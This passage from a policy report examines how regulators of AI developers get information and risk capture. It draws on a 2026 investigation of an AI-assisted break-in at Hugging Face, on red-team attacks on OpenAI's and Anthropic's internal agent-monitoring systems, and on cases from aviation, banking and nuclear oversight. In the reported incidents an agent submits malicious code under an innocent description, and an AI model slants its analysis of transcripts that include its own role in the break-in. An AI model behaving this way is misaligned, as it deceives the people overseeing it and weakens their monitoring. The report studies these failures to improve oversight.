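A company can also overwhelm an overseer with information. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, called this "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She defined it as the excessive use of information, and of the burden of processing it, to gain control over regulators' decisions.

Wagner was writing about how American agencies make rules. An agency must consider the comments it receives, and a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Commenters don't have to be brief or clear. Companies therefore have good reason to submit long technical filings, and even a company that doesn't want to confuse anyone will include every argument it might later need in court. Groups with fewer experts cannot keep up and drop out, which leaves the agency's staff with a mass of material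 that only the industry can readily explain. Wagner, Barnes and Peters later studied American rules on toxic air pollutants in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). They found that industry submitted around four-fifths of the comments and, before the agency proposed a rule, made nearly all the recorded informal contacts.

An inspector inside an AI company can ignore filings that a rule-making agency would have to answer. But AI systems produce unmanageable amounts of evidence even when no one intends it. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word). If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

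The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided free use of the model, valued at about $400,000, and raised the speed limit tenfold over the three visits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which the investigators had no time to read. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, Sol did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description.

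Sol had taken part in the break-in itself, and 122 of the transcripts in the final batch were its own. The investigators never caught it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. An overseer that relies on a developer's model to examine that same model is using a tool with a conflict of interest. The overseer could avoid this by running another developer's open-weight model on the premises, though that model would probably be less capable.

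Complexity matters even when the volume is manageable. Suppose the inspector in the earlier example recognises danger in only half of the dangerous runs they read. The probability of finding at least one then drops from 60% to about 34%. The inspector would have to read 10 runs to do about as well as an expert reading 5.

### Direct access to the systems

Evaluators depend less on what the developer chooses to show them when they can examine its systems themselves. METR's evaluator at Anthropic could attack the live monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar exercise at OpenAI that overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. For three weeks, one METR employee and one Redwood employee had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documentation, and the settings and instructions of its monitoring system. They also interviewed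 about a dozen researchers and engineers.

| Assessment | People | Time | Main evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | Direct attacks on live systems | Covered only part of the monitoring |
| The Hugging Face break-in | 3 | 6 days over three visits | Transcripts and messages supplied by OpenAI, interviews with staff | No use of the main model, no direct access to infrastructure data |
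| OpenAI's agent monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | Code, settings, documents, interviews with staff | Did not cover changes already under way |

In the exercise at OpenAI, as in the one at Anthropic, outside evaluators found weaknesses that the company had not known about. This is the best evidence so far that inside access lets outsiders learn things a developer could not have told them. The evaluators did not need anyone at the company to suspect a problem first, because they could read how the system worked and try to defeat it.

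The inspectors had less opportunity to find out what happened afterwards. The pair at OpenAI wrote the company a 61-page internal report on a monitoring system that OpenAI was already changing. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated those claims. So a short assessment can establish that a safeguard was weak on a particular date, but leave the public relying on the developer's word that it has improved.

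All three exercises involved private evaluators invited by the developers. A government inspector with the same access would face the same volume of material and the same unfamiliar code. An inspector with legal powers could insist on the fuller set of transcripts, but would still have to realise that the first set was incomplete.

### What the 2025 laws left out

Most regulators have far less information than these evaluators had. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined how four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, dealt with models that a developer uses only inside the company. The four were the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

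In some cases it was unclear whether the rules applied. SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use, but neither defines key terms such as "extensively". The federal bill called for tests of dangers such as loss of control, but would have allowed enforcement only once a developer released a model outside the company.

Kwon and Casper also found that the rules were written as if a product changes at distinct moments. Developers can adjust an internal model continuously, connect it to other systems and give it new permissions, all without a release. California and New York require regular summaries but do not define which changes call for an update in between. In the EU, the provider decides whether a change is "material" enough to require a new assessment.

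California's SB 53 is the clearest example of how a regulator can end up with only the developer's account. The state does not receive the data behind the summaries the law requires and has no independent way to verify them. In the example of the 20 test runs, the state would read only the developer's description of all 20, without seeing even the 5 runs the developer had picked.

The laws give regulators some other ways to get information. California requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and protects certain employees who raise concerns. New York allows only 72 hours for incident reports and requires developers to register, though registration does not reveal which systems they run internally. The federal bill would have let officials demand code, data and model weights, but they would first have had to know which companies to investigate. Kwon and Casper call this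 a circular problem, because oversight depends on information that only oversight could compel. Illinois has since required an outside audit, which gives regulators a second source. The EU's power to evaluate models goes further, although officials need some reason to suspect a model before they ask to see it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows the risk of leaving tests to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States and may by law delegate much of that work to manufacturers. About 1,500 Boeing employees checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised them. By November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. These plans set out how Boeing would show that each part of the aircraft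 met the rules.

The aircraft had a new system called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed conditions. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. Boeing did not send certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed.

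Boeing also had test results that would have worried the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, that at least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result and none told the agency. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings activated it on two flights that crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training.

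In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must now review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf and assigns its own advisers to stay in contact with them. Congress also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff and told the FAA to strengthen its technical expertise.

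Unlike most AI regulators, the FAA had detailed standards and could refuse to certify an aircraft. This makes its failure more worrying for AI, because even a regulator with real power did not learn about a decisive change. The FAA had looked at an earlier, milder version of MCAS, and nobody sent the relevant engineers the new figures. A regulator that receives a summary every three months could easily miss a similar change to a model that the developer modifies every week.

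### What employees can tell an overseer

Several people at Boeing had information that the FAA needed. An overseer who can talk freely to staff may be able to reach such people and compare official accounts with what those doing the work have seen. However, staff may be reluctant to speak. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees of AI developers may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluators cannot see.

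A dispute at OpenAI made this a practical concern. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dismissed three safety team members for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

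*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's response and the researchers' account, which they gave in a letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally, but not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

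OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face break-in. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

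Outsiders cannot settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers did, and the main evidence linking the dismissals to METR is Korbak's account of a conversation. Wang's case may have had nothing to do with evaluators. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, but OpenAI chose METR again in November.

Even so, both accounts give the remaining staff reason to be careful. If Korbak is right, an employee can lose a job for talking to an evaluator in the wrong way. If OpenAI is right, an employee whose job is to help an evaluator can still break the rules, and the company's public statements have not made clear to colleagues what is allowed. Many would respond by saying less. The harm to an evaluator would be hard to detect, because a cautious employee answers the question asked and leaves out anything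 else that seemed odd.

Government inspectors, at least in older industries, have an advantage over private evaluators in talking to staff. Under American nuclear rules, inspectors may consult workers privately about radiation safety, workers may privately bring problems to inspectors, and a plant may not punish an employee for giving information to the regulator. OpenAI's rules on whom Apollo's assessors may talk to are close to the opposite. California's whistleblower protections for AI staff cover reports to public authorities and to people in the company with the power to act. An employee who confides in a private evaluator has much weaker protection, so embedded evaluators would benefit from a contract that expressly protects those conversations.

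### Getting evidence the developer did not choose

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as internal risk staff, which would remove many of these obstacles. An evaluator who can see the same code and logs as a normal employee can follow an unexpected lead without submitting a request. But equal access does not help when the staff lack access too. OpenAI told the Hugging Face investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Even with the same permissions, an evaluator would lack the knowledge of an employee of three years, who knows which systems break and whom to ask.

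Developers understandably want to log what evaluators look at, in case secrets leak. Charnock and colleagues suggest such logging as a security measure, but they do not discuss its main drawback, which is that the developer can tell from a log of an evaluator's searches where the investigation is heading. A separate security team could hold the log and release it only if there were signs of a leak.

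The easiest improvement is probably for overseers to choose their own sample, and the Hugging Face investigation provides a model. The overseer writes the selection rule and the developer runs it on the complete records. The overseer then takes a second set of records from the same events, draws some entries at random and checks how many appear in the first set. If only 3 in 15 do, the first set is incomplete. When both sets come from the developer, someone determined to hide an event could remove it from both. But that is much harder than leaving a few files out of a folder, and it would require deliberate deception, which is riskier for a company than making a favourable selection.

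Unannounced visits address a different kind of selection, in which staff who know when a review is coming can tidy documents and rehearse answers. Inspectors in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene arrive without warning to see normal conditions, and the possibility of a visit also encourages companies to behave well between inspections. Charnock and colleagues see practical difficulties at AI developers, where evaluators need vetting, equipment and supervised access, staff must be available at short notice, and the company might have to interrupt an expensive training run. Developers might also refuse such visits while access is voluntary.

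The benefit of a surprise inspection depends on what the inspector wants to check. With a few days' notice, a lab would find it hard to rewrite a large archive of logs convincingly. It could more easily make sure that staff were reading the alerts from a monitoring system, or that engineers who routinely bypass the system when they are in a hurry stopped doing so. An evaluator who already has an account and a desk at the lab could check such things without warning by asking to see that day's alerts. Continuous access would therefore provide most of the benefit of surprise without the expense of arranging a surprise inspection.

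Other measures would do little for an overseer that cannot understand what it finds. Inspectors with in-house expertise can ask awkward questions without prompting and recognise evasive answers, but this expertise is the slowest remedy to put in place. General knowledge of machine learning is not enough, because each developer has its own infrastructure, and many of the people who already know it work for the developer. Borrowing experts from the companies creates a further conflict of interest. If an institute trains its own experts instead, it will need to keep them long enough to use what they have learned.

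### The cost of keeping a distance

Keeping overseers out of a developer's building, so that they do not grow close to the people they watch, leaves them knowing less and depending more on what the developer tells them. An official who reads the developer's summary in another city has no colleagues at the company to please, but can judge only the facts in the summary. The official may therefore approve exactly what the company wanted approved, just as a sympathetic inspector would.

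The FAA came to a similar view of its own methods. In January 2024, after the reforms, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The agency's head, Michael Whitaker, told a Senate committee that June that its approach had been too hands-off and too reliant on paperwork audits. The FAA responded by sending more inspectors into the factories. A document audit could not easily have revealed the missing bolts, because Boeing had no record of removing the panel.

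A testing institute can find out from its own offices whether a model can break into a computer network, because it designs the test, runs it and reads the results. Moving its staff into the developer's building would add little. But an overseer who stays outside cannot check how much of the developer's internal AI activity escapes monitoring, or whether anyone acts on the alerts, and has to accept the developer's answer.

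## How inspectors come to share the developer's outlook

An inspector who moves into a developer's offices to see more will spend most working days with the people under inspection. They explain the systems, answer questions and eat lunch with the inspector, and most of them are clever and well-meaning. After some months the inspector may start to judge problems as they do, even though nobody has offered a bribe or made a threat. A bypassed control may then seem like a sensible shortcut before a deadline, and a missing record like a gap that everyone already knows about.

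Cultural capture, or going native, happens when inspectors come to share the developer's outlook. These inspectors report exactly what they believe, unlike an evaluator who knowingly softens a finding to keep access. A legal right of access removes the fear of exclusion, but it does nothing to correct a report that the inspector sincerely believes.

### Identity, status and relationships

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Kwak (2014) asks why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the crash of 2008. Self-interest explains some of it, but many officials seem to have sincerely believed that lightly regulated markets were good for the public. To explain why that belief spread so easily among them, Kwak describes three channels of influence that work without any argument about the merits of a policy.

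Inspectors can come to share the developer's outlook through group identity. People trust those they see as part of their own group, and groups form easily. In experiments, strangers whom researchers sorted by some trivial attribute gave more money to their own side and punished it less. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An employee of the bank's main regulator, which kept a team on site, said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had mistaken the employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself.

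An inspector at an AI developer could come to identify with the lab's staff. The inspector may have the same degree as the lab's safety researchers, read the same papers and worry about the same dangers. An inspector who sees the staff as colleagues will give their explanations a benefit of the doubt that an outsider's complaint doesn't get.

Status can sway even an inspector who feels no kinship with the company. People defer to those of high status and copy their opinions, even when the status has nothing to do with the question. In one experiment, players who wore a "star" label, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random, received better offers in a bargaining game. Banks had wealth and glamour, and by the 1990s Nobel laureates also supported financial innovation. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between an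 old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new one with famous supporters.

An inspector's contacts at a frontier lab may include people who invented the methods the inspector studied at university. If one of them says that a worrying test result is an artefact of the test, the inspector may drop the concern because of who said it. The inspector would probably call this deferring to expertise, and sometimes that would be right.

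Relationships are the third channel. People dislike harming someone they see often and whose good opinion they want. Kwak cites a study in which supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues sitting behind them, who could watch them work, but only when their shifts overlapped often. Even a single meeting can have some effect. A blogger invited to a US Treasury briefing, where the only material benefit was cookies, wrote afterwards of having been "corrupted, a little". An inspector who writes that a particular engineer's monitoring system failed will meet that engineer in the kitchen the next morning. This can influence the inspector even if they don't want a job at the company.

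Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where regulators resemble the people they regulate and share many social connections with them, where the industry has high status and a social purpose regulators can identify with, and where the issues are so technical that it is unclear who gains from a policy. Frontier AI fits this description at least as well as banking did. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, applies the three channels to AI regulators and warns that close partnerships with companies can strengthen them. The brief is theoretical and does not study any AI regulator at work.

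Proof would be hard to get even with such a study. A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of status by handing out stars at random, but a real official's belief always has several possible causes, including that the company's argument was good. Carpenter and Moss also require an action by the industry before they call something capture, and an engineer who is friendly to a visitor has not obviously taken one. Kwak accepts that cultural capture will often fall short of their strict definition, but still takes it seriously, partly because it lasts. Unlike an official who favours a company for money, one who has adopted its outlook has no reason to switch sides for a better offer.

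### The Beim report and the Segarra recordings

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest Wall Street banks, provides an unusually detailed record of deference among overseers. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, what it should learn from the financial crisis it had failed to foresee. Beim worked with eight senior officials, had permission to ask anyone anything, and interviewed dozens of staff on the understanding that his report would stay secret. The commission investigating the crisis released the report two years later.

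The report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their superiors, and layers of vetting that weakened the examiners' findings. Some staff thought that supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks". One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to ProPublica, senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark, and he refused.

In *Testimony of David O. Beim*, given to a Senate subcommittee, Beim (2014) calls capture strong when a regulator gives companies a benefit they want, such as protection from competition, and weak when it enforces unwelcome rules timidly. Carpenter and Moss define the terms differently, by whether the public would be better off without the regulator. Beim said the 2009 review had found no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's, but had found "a great deal" of timidity.

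Beim attributes the timidity only partly to culture. Officials get ahead by agreeing with their colleagues, and many hope for a job at a bank. They also need bankers to explain things to them. When Beim ran investment banking at Bankers Trust around 1980, the New York Fed asked for a briefing on swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. His team explained them candidly for several hours, but the officials left with only an elementary understanding. Beim thinks a confrontational regulator gets only the facts. An examiner who stays polite for that reason is acting strategically and hasn't adopted the bankers' outlook, though it would be hard to tell the difference in a meeting.

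The report's evidence is limited. Beim's team interviewed people at only one institution, just after a disaster, when everyone was looking for an explanation. The team also had no tougher agency to compare it with. But the interviewees were describing their own employer and had little to gain from calling it deferential.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience in bank compliance, was the kind of recruit the report had called for. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired her as one of a new group of specialist examiners and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. It dismissed her after seven months. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

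Many of the recordings concern a January 2012 deal in which Goldman, for a fee, temporarily held some shares belonging to the Spanish bank Santander. This let Santander report a stronger capital position. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman and had helped Beim with the 2009 report, called the deal "legal but shady" and told his team he wanted to keep Goldman's executives nervous. Segarra had found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain the Fed's non-objection. When the team met Goldman, an executive said the clause was there for Goldman's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards one examiner worried that too many questions would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future, even though the law requires banks to answer the Fed's requests for information.

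Segarra lost her job in a dispute over whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it did not. She and another examiner say that specialists stationed at other banks agreed with her at a review in April 2012. In May a colleague on the Goldman team pointed to a section on conflicts in the bank's published code of conduct. Silva spent a tense meeting urging her to say that Goldman had a policy, even if it was a poor one. She refused, but offered to let her superiors overrule her once she had submitted her findings. He fired her a week later. Two compliance experts who read the code for ProPublica thought it fell short of what the Fed's guidance required.

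The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra purely for her performance. Goldman said she was wrong and that it had long taken a comprehensive approach to conflicts. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and on the recordings she sometimes interrupts people, including her bosses. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the facts did not fit the statute she had sued under, and did not rule on whether the Fed had retaliated.

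Dudley defended the New York Fed at the hearing where Beim testified (Senate Banking Committee, *Regulatory Capture*, 2015). He said that the Fed's lawyers had judged the Santander deal legal, that the Bank of Spain had not objected, and that the Fed had made Goldman correct any impression that the Fed had approved the deal. He also said that the New York Fed had carried out the vast majority of Beim's recommendations, that willingness to speak up now counted in examiners' annual reviews, and that teams stationed at banks had to spend more time at headquarters.

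The recordings are less direct evidence of going native than their fame suggests. Goldman does not appear to have asked anyone to restrain Segarra. The pressure on her came from colleagues and managers. One manager praised her hard work and then told her to be more "relational", and to use the word "definitely" only when others agreed. Silva did not admire the bank either, and he blamed the Fed's own general counsel for restraining him over Santander. The case suggests that a newcomer can pick up a deferential outlook from fellow examiners without becoming friendly with anyone at the bank, and that an organisation that values agreement will find it hard to keep staff who don't. An AI testing institute that sent new staff to join an established team at a developer could have the same problem.

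### Factory auditors and Dutch supervisors

Other fields offer larger samples, which are needed because one institution's troubles cannot show how common the problem is. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 factories and other suppliers around the world. The auditors, who were private like embedded evaluators, checked suppliers against codes of conduct. They reported fewer violations at suppliers their audit team had visited before.

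Returning auditors may have found fewer violations because familiarity made them lenient, because the factory had fixed what they found the first time, or because it had learned where they tend to look. If factories improve between visits, a new team arriving at the same stage should find fewer violations too, so comparing new and returning auditors on equally late visits would help separate improvement from the other two explanations. Leniency and predictability are both reasons to send someone new, while real improvement is not.

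*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* also reports that audit teams with less experience or training tend to list fewer violations. Auditing experience therefore seems to help auditors find violations, while familiarity with a particular site seems to make them find fewer. AI evaluators may find it hard to gain experience without also becoming familiar with a particular company, because much of what they need to learn is how that company's systems work.

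A 2014 survey comes closer to measuring identity. For *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) sent anonymous questionnaires to supervisors at the Dutch central bank, where both worked, and at the Dutch financial markets authority. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". They also rated their own performance as they thought their boss would. On average, they had spent about five years in the financial sector before becoming supervisors.

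Those with longer careers in the sector identified with it more, and those who identified with it more gave themselves lower ratings. Both links were weak. The correlation between past years in the sector and identification was 0.17, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. The survey also measured everything at one time, so it can't show that identification came first. A boss's opinion is also a questionable measure of capture. At the New York Fed that Beim described, an examiner who had absorbed the banks' outlook might have received the excellent reviews that Segarra did not.

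The most useful finding is that supervisors who strongly identified as supervisors did not tend to perform worse when they also identified with the financial sector. If this holds for AI, an inspector could feel at home among a lab's researchers and still do the job well, provided that inspecting is also a profession with its own standards and colleagues. Bank supervisors have had generations to develop such a profession. Embedded evaluation of AI companies began in 2026, and most of its practitioners probably think of themselves as AI researchers.

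### What is different about AI

AI companies and safety officials describe the research community as small and close-knit, and they cite this to defend the overlap between evaluators and labs. An evaluator may therefore know many of the developer's staff before the first day on site. Whether these relationships have softened any published finding is conjecture.

Some evaluators have also done research with developers. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI on scheming is a documented example. Co-authors share credit for a method, which gives both a reason to think well of it. An evaluator who helped develop a safeguard and later has to judge whether it works is in an uncomfortable position, even if the developer never mentions the collaboration. Any influence on later judgements is, again, a guess.

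Shared beliefs about risk are harder to assess. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who usually join because they want to protect the environment, and whose self-image helps them resist the companies they regulate. Many AI evaluators also chose their work out of concern about dangerous technology. Engineers at a chemical company seldom tell an inspector that they took the job to prevent pollution, but evaluators at an AI lab will meet safety researchers who say they chose their work for the same reason the evaluators did.

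An evaluator who agrees with the company about the danger could also come to accept its view of what to do about it. For example, the evaluator may come to believe that a careful developer should stay at the frontier so that a careless one doesn't take the lead, and then hesitate to publish anything that would slow the careful one down. People who learned about AI risk from the same literature may also overlook the same dangers. These effects are plausible, but the claims are not based on documented cases.

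The last peculiarity is that overseers use the developers' own models to read evidence. This has no parallel in Kwak's account, because it needs no human contact. The Hugging Face investigators documented GPT-5.6 Sol's bias towards the agents whose transcripts it read. It is conjecture that a developer's model would also make an overseer more sympathetic to the developer. But a person who reads a mild summary first may not open the transcript, and if they do, they will tend to interpret it as mild too. Overseers could test for this by giving the same records to models from two developers and comparing how serious each makes the same event sound.

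It is also unclear how long the process takes. The supervisor quoted in Beim's report saw it within three weeks, but that is one person's impression. The embedded assessments of 2026, all by private evaluators, run from six days to four months, whereas the New York Fed leaves examiners at one bank for three to five years. Nobody yet knows how years inside one AI developer would affect the outlook of an evaluator or a government inspector.

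### The dispute over effective altruism

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to both the developers and effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Some White House officials and AI executives also considered the existing safety groups too closely tied to the top companies.

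Curi gives two examples of personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that people from the labs are well suited to judging what models can do.

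The two accusations predict opposite errors. An evaluator too loyal to a company would understate the danger from its models, while one committed to a movement that fears AI might overstate it. The second would be a bias, but not regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the movement is not the industry under oversight. Some critics of the Environmental Protection Agency similarly say that environmental groups have captured it.

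METR's reply deals well with money and the timing of the board appointment, but not with identity or relationships, which can create bias without either. Still, a marriage or a shared philosophy is a reason to check someone's work and does not show that the work is wrong. The investigators of the break-in published how much of the relevant activity their first transcripts had missed, which people anxious to protect OpenAI would be unlikely to do. Readers who suspect a bias towards alarm can ask whether the evidence supports such severe conclusions, but confidentiality makes it difficult to check for bias in either direction.

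Some of the critics also have a stake in the answer. According to Curi, the White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself, and doubts about independent evaluators make that position easier to defend. A rule that excluded everyone with ties to either the labs or the movement would probably exclude many of the available experts.

### The case for staying a long time

The closeness that makes capture possible also has large benefits. An inspector who has followed a lab for a year knows how its systems fit together, who actually makes the decisions, and which of its habits are unusual. The company also has more trouble rehearsing its answers under constant attention, and the inspector can more easily notice changes between formal reviews. The Federal Reserve took this approach with the largest banks. In 2014 it kept a team of 15 to 20 people on each of the eight most important.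 So few companies work at the frontier of AI that a government could afford to do the same.

Kwak concedes much of this, noting that close relationships can also help regulators and companies share information and cooperate. Beim goes further, saying that only a collaborative relationship gives real insight into a bank. Defenders of long postings can therefore accept that familiarity is risky but think it is riskier for inspectors to know too little about the company.

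The disagreement comes down to whether an inspector's growing trust in the staff is deserved. Suppose that 30% of the ambiguous alerts from a lab's monitoring system reflect a real problem, and that engineers describe harmless alerts as harmless 95% of the time. On arrival, the inspector assumes that they would also explain away half of the real problems, out of haste or wishful thinking. When an engineer says that an alert is harmless, the chance that it is real is then

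(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.18.

Six months later, the inspector believes that these engineers would explain away only one real problem in ten, rather than one in two. This lowers the estimated chance that the alert is real to about 4%. An inspector who follows up anything with more than a 10% chance of being real would have investigated the alert in the first week, but will now ignore the same alert with the same explanation.

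An inspector may lower their estimate of how often a lab's engineers explain away problems. If the engineers really do explain away only one problem in ten, the inspector has learned something valuable and can spend the time elsewhere. But if the estimate fell because the engineers are pleasant and impressive, the inspector has adopted the developer's outlook. Introspection can't distinguish the two cases because they feel the same to the inspector.

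Checking past decisions might show whether the inspector's new trust is justified. The inspector, or better a colleague who has never met the engineers, randomly selects 50 of the alerts that the staff explained away and investigates each one fully. If the trust is justified, about 2 of the 50 should be real problems. If the inspector's first estimate was right, there should be about 9. The check is laborious and works only for claims that someone can verify afterwards. It would not help with a broad judgement such as whether the company takes safety seriously, where an inspector's sympathies can have the most influence.

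For broad judgements, Kwak suggests making people confront the opposing case. In an experiment on legal disputes, both sides became less biased after listing the weaknesses of their own positions, and they settled more easily. An inspector could write the strongest argument against a favourable conclusion before signing it. Kwak also proposes recruiting regulators from a wider range of backgrounds and formally assigning some of them to disagree. An AI institute could hire people from aviation safety or financial auditing. They would have less reason to be in awe of a famous machine-learning researcher, but would need longer to understand the researcher's explanations.

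Inspectors can also follow a company for a long time without working in its offices. British bank supervisors follow the same banks continuously but work mostly from their own offices. An AI inspector with remote access to logs and code could gain much of the same technical knowledge as one on site while working alongside other inspectors. But the remote inspector would miss many of the casual conversations in which staff admit to worries, which are hard to replace with video calls.

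## Rotating inspectors and reviewing their work from outside

Regulators that station inspectors at one company for years usually limit how long each inspector may stay. Rotation interrupts the friendships that make a harsh report awkward to write, and brings in someone with no earlier judgements to defend. It can also give departing inspectors a reason to be thorough, because their successors will examine the same systems and could find embarrassing omissions.

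Rotating inspectors does not change their organisation's motives. Even if METR replaced its whole team at a developer, it would still want the developer to renew its access. Rotation also achieves little if a new inspector joins a team that already shares the company's outlook.

### Nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has unusually detailed rules on rotating inspectors. Its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) limits a resident inspector to ten years at one plant, unless headquarters approves an extension. Promotion to senior resident does not restart the ten-year count. A former resident should not normally return to the same plant, and can do so only after at least four years in other posts. The NRC also discourages short stays, so a resident who has just relocated should not move again within four years without special approval. Plants with one or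 two reactors have two residents, and plants with three reactors have three, so when one resident leaves, another usually still knows the plant.

Until September 2025, the NRC limited resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. The agency's inspector general had found that its guidance contained both a strict seven-year maximum and a newer process for making exceptions, and warned that this inconsistency could undermine confidence in the regulator and create the appearance of a conflict of interest (NRC OIG, 2025). The NRC responded by deleting the strict version and keeping the one that allowed exceptions. Its commissioners then raised the limit to ten years because the agency was still struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). One commissioner explained in a published vote that residents live near their plants, so the old limit forced them to move at least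 every seven years.

The NRC's staff argued that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* contains the main ones. A manager watches each inspector work on site at least once a year, where practicable, and records the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal. Resident inspectors spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Senior regional managers are expected to visit every plant about once every two years.

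During these visits, managers also ask the plant's staff about the inspectors, including whether there have been serious conflicts over findings. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism, and these conversations are much better at revealing antagonism, because staff have good reason to complain about an inspector who treats the plant unfairly but no reason to complain about one who goes easy on it. To detect leniency, managers have to rely more on their own observations, such as whether the inspector independently verifies what the plant reports.

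The outside checks weakened around the time the limit rose. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that the NRC gave itself a red rating, the worst available, on keeping residents objective through diverse experience. The agency blamed the late-2025 government shutdown and expected to recover in 2026. A revised programme announced in 2026 keeps at least two residents at each plant but makes broader inspections by regional staff smaller and less frequent. Residents may therefore stay longer while fewer colleagues from elsewhere inspect the same plant. The commissioners asked for a later assessment of how the ten-year limit affects recruitment and retention, but not of whether inspectors in their ninth year find less than newcomers do.

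### Audit partners

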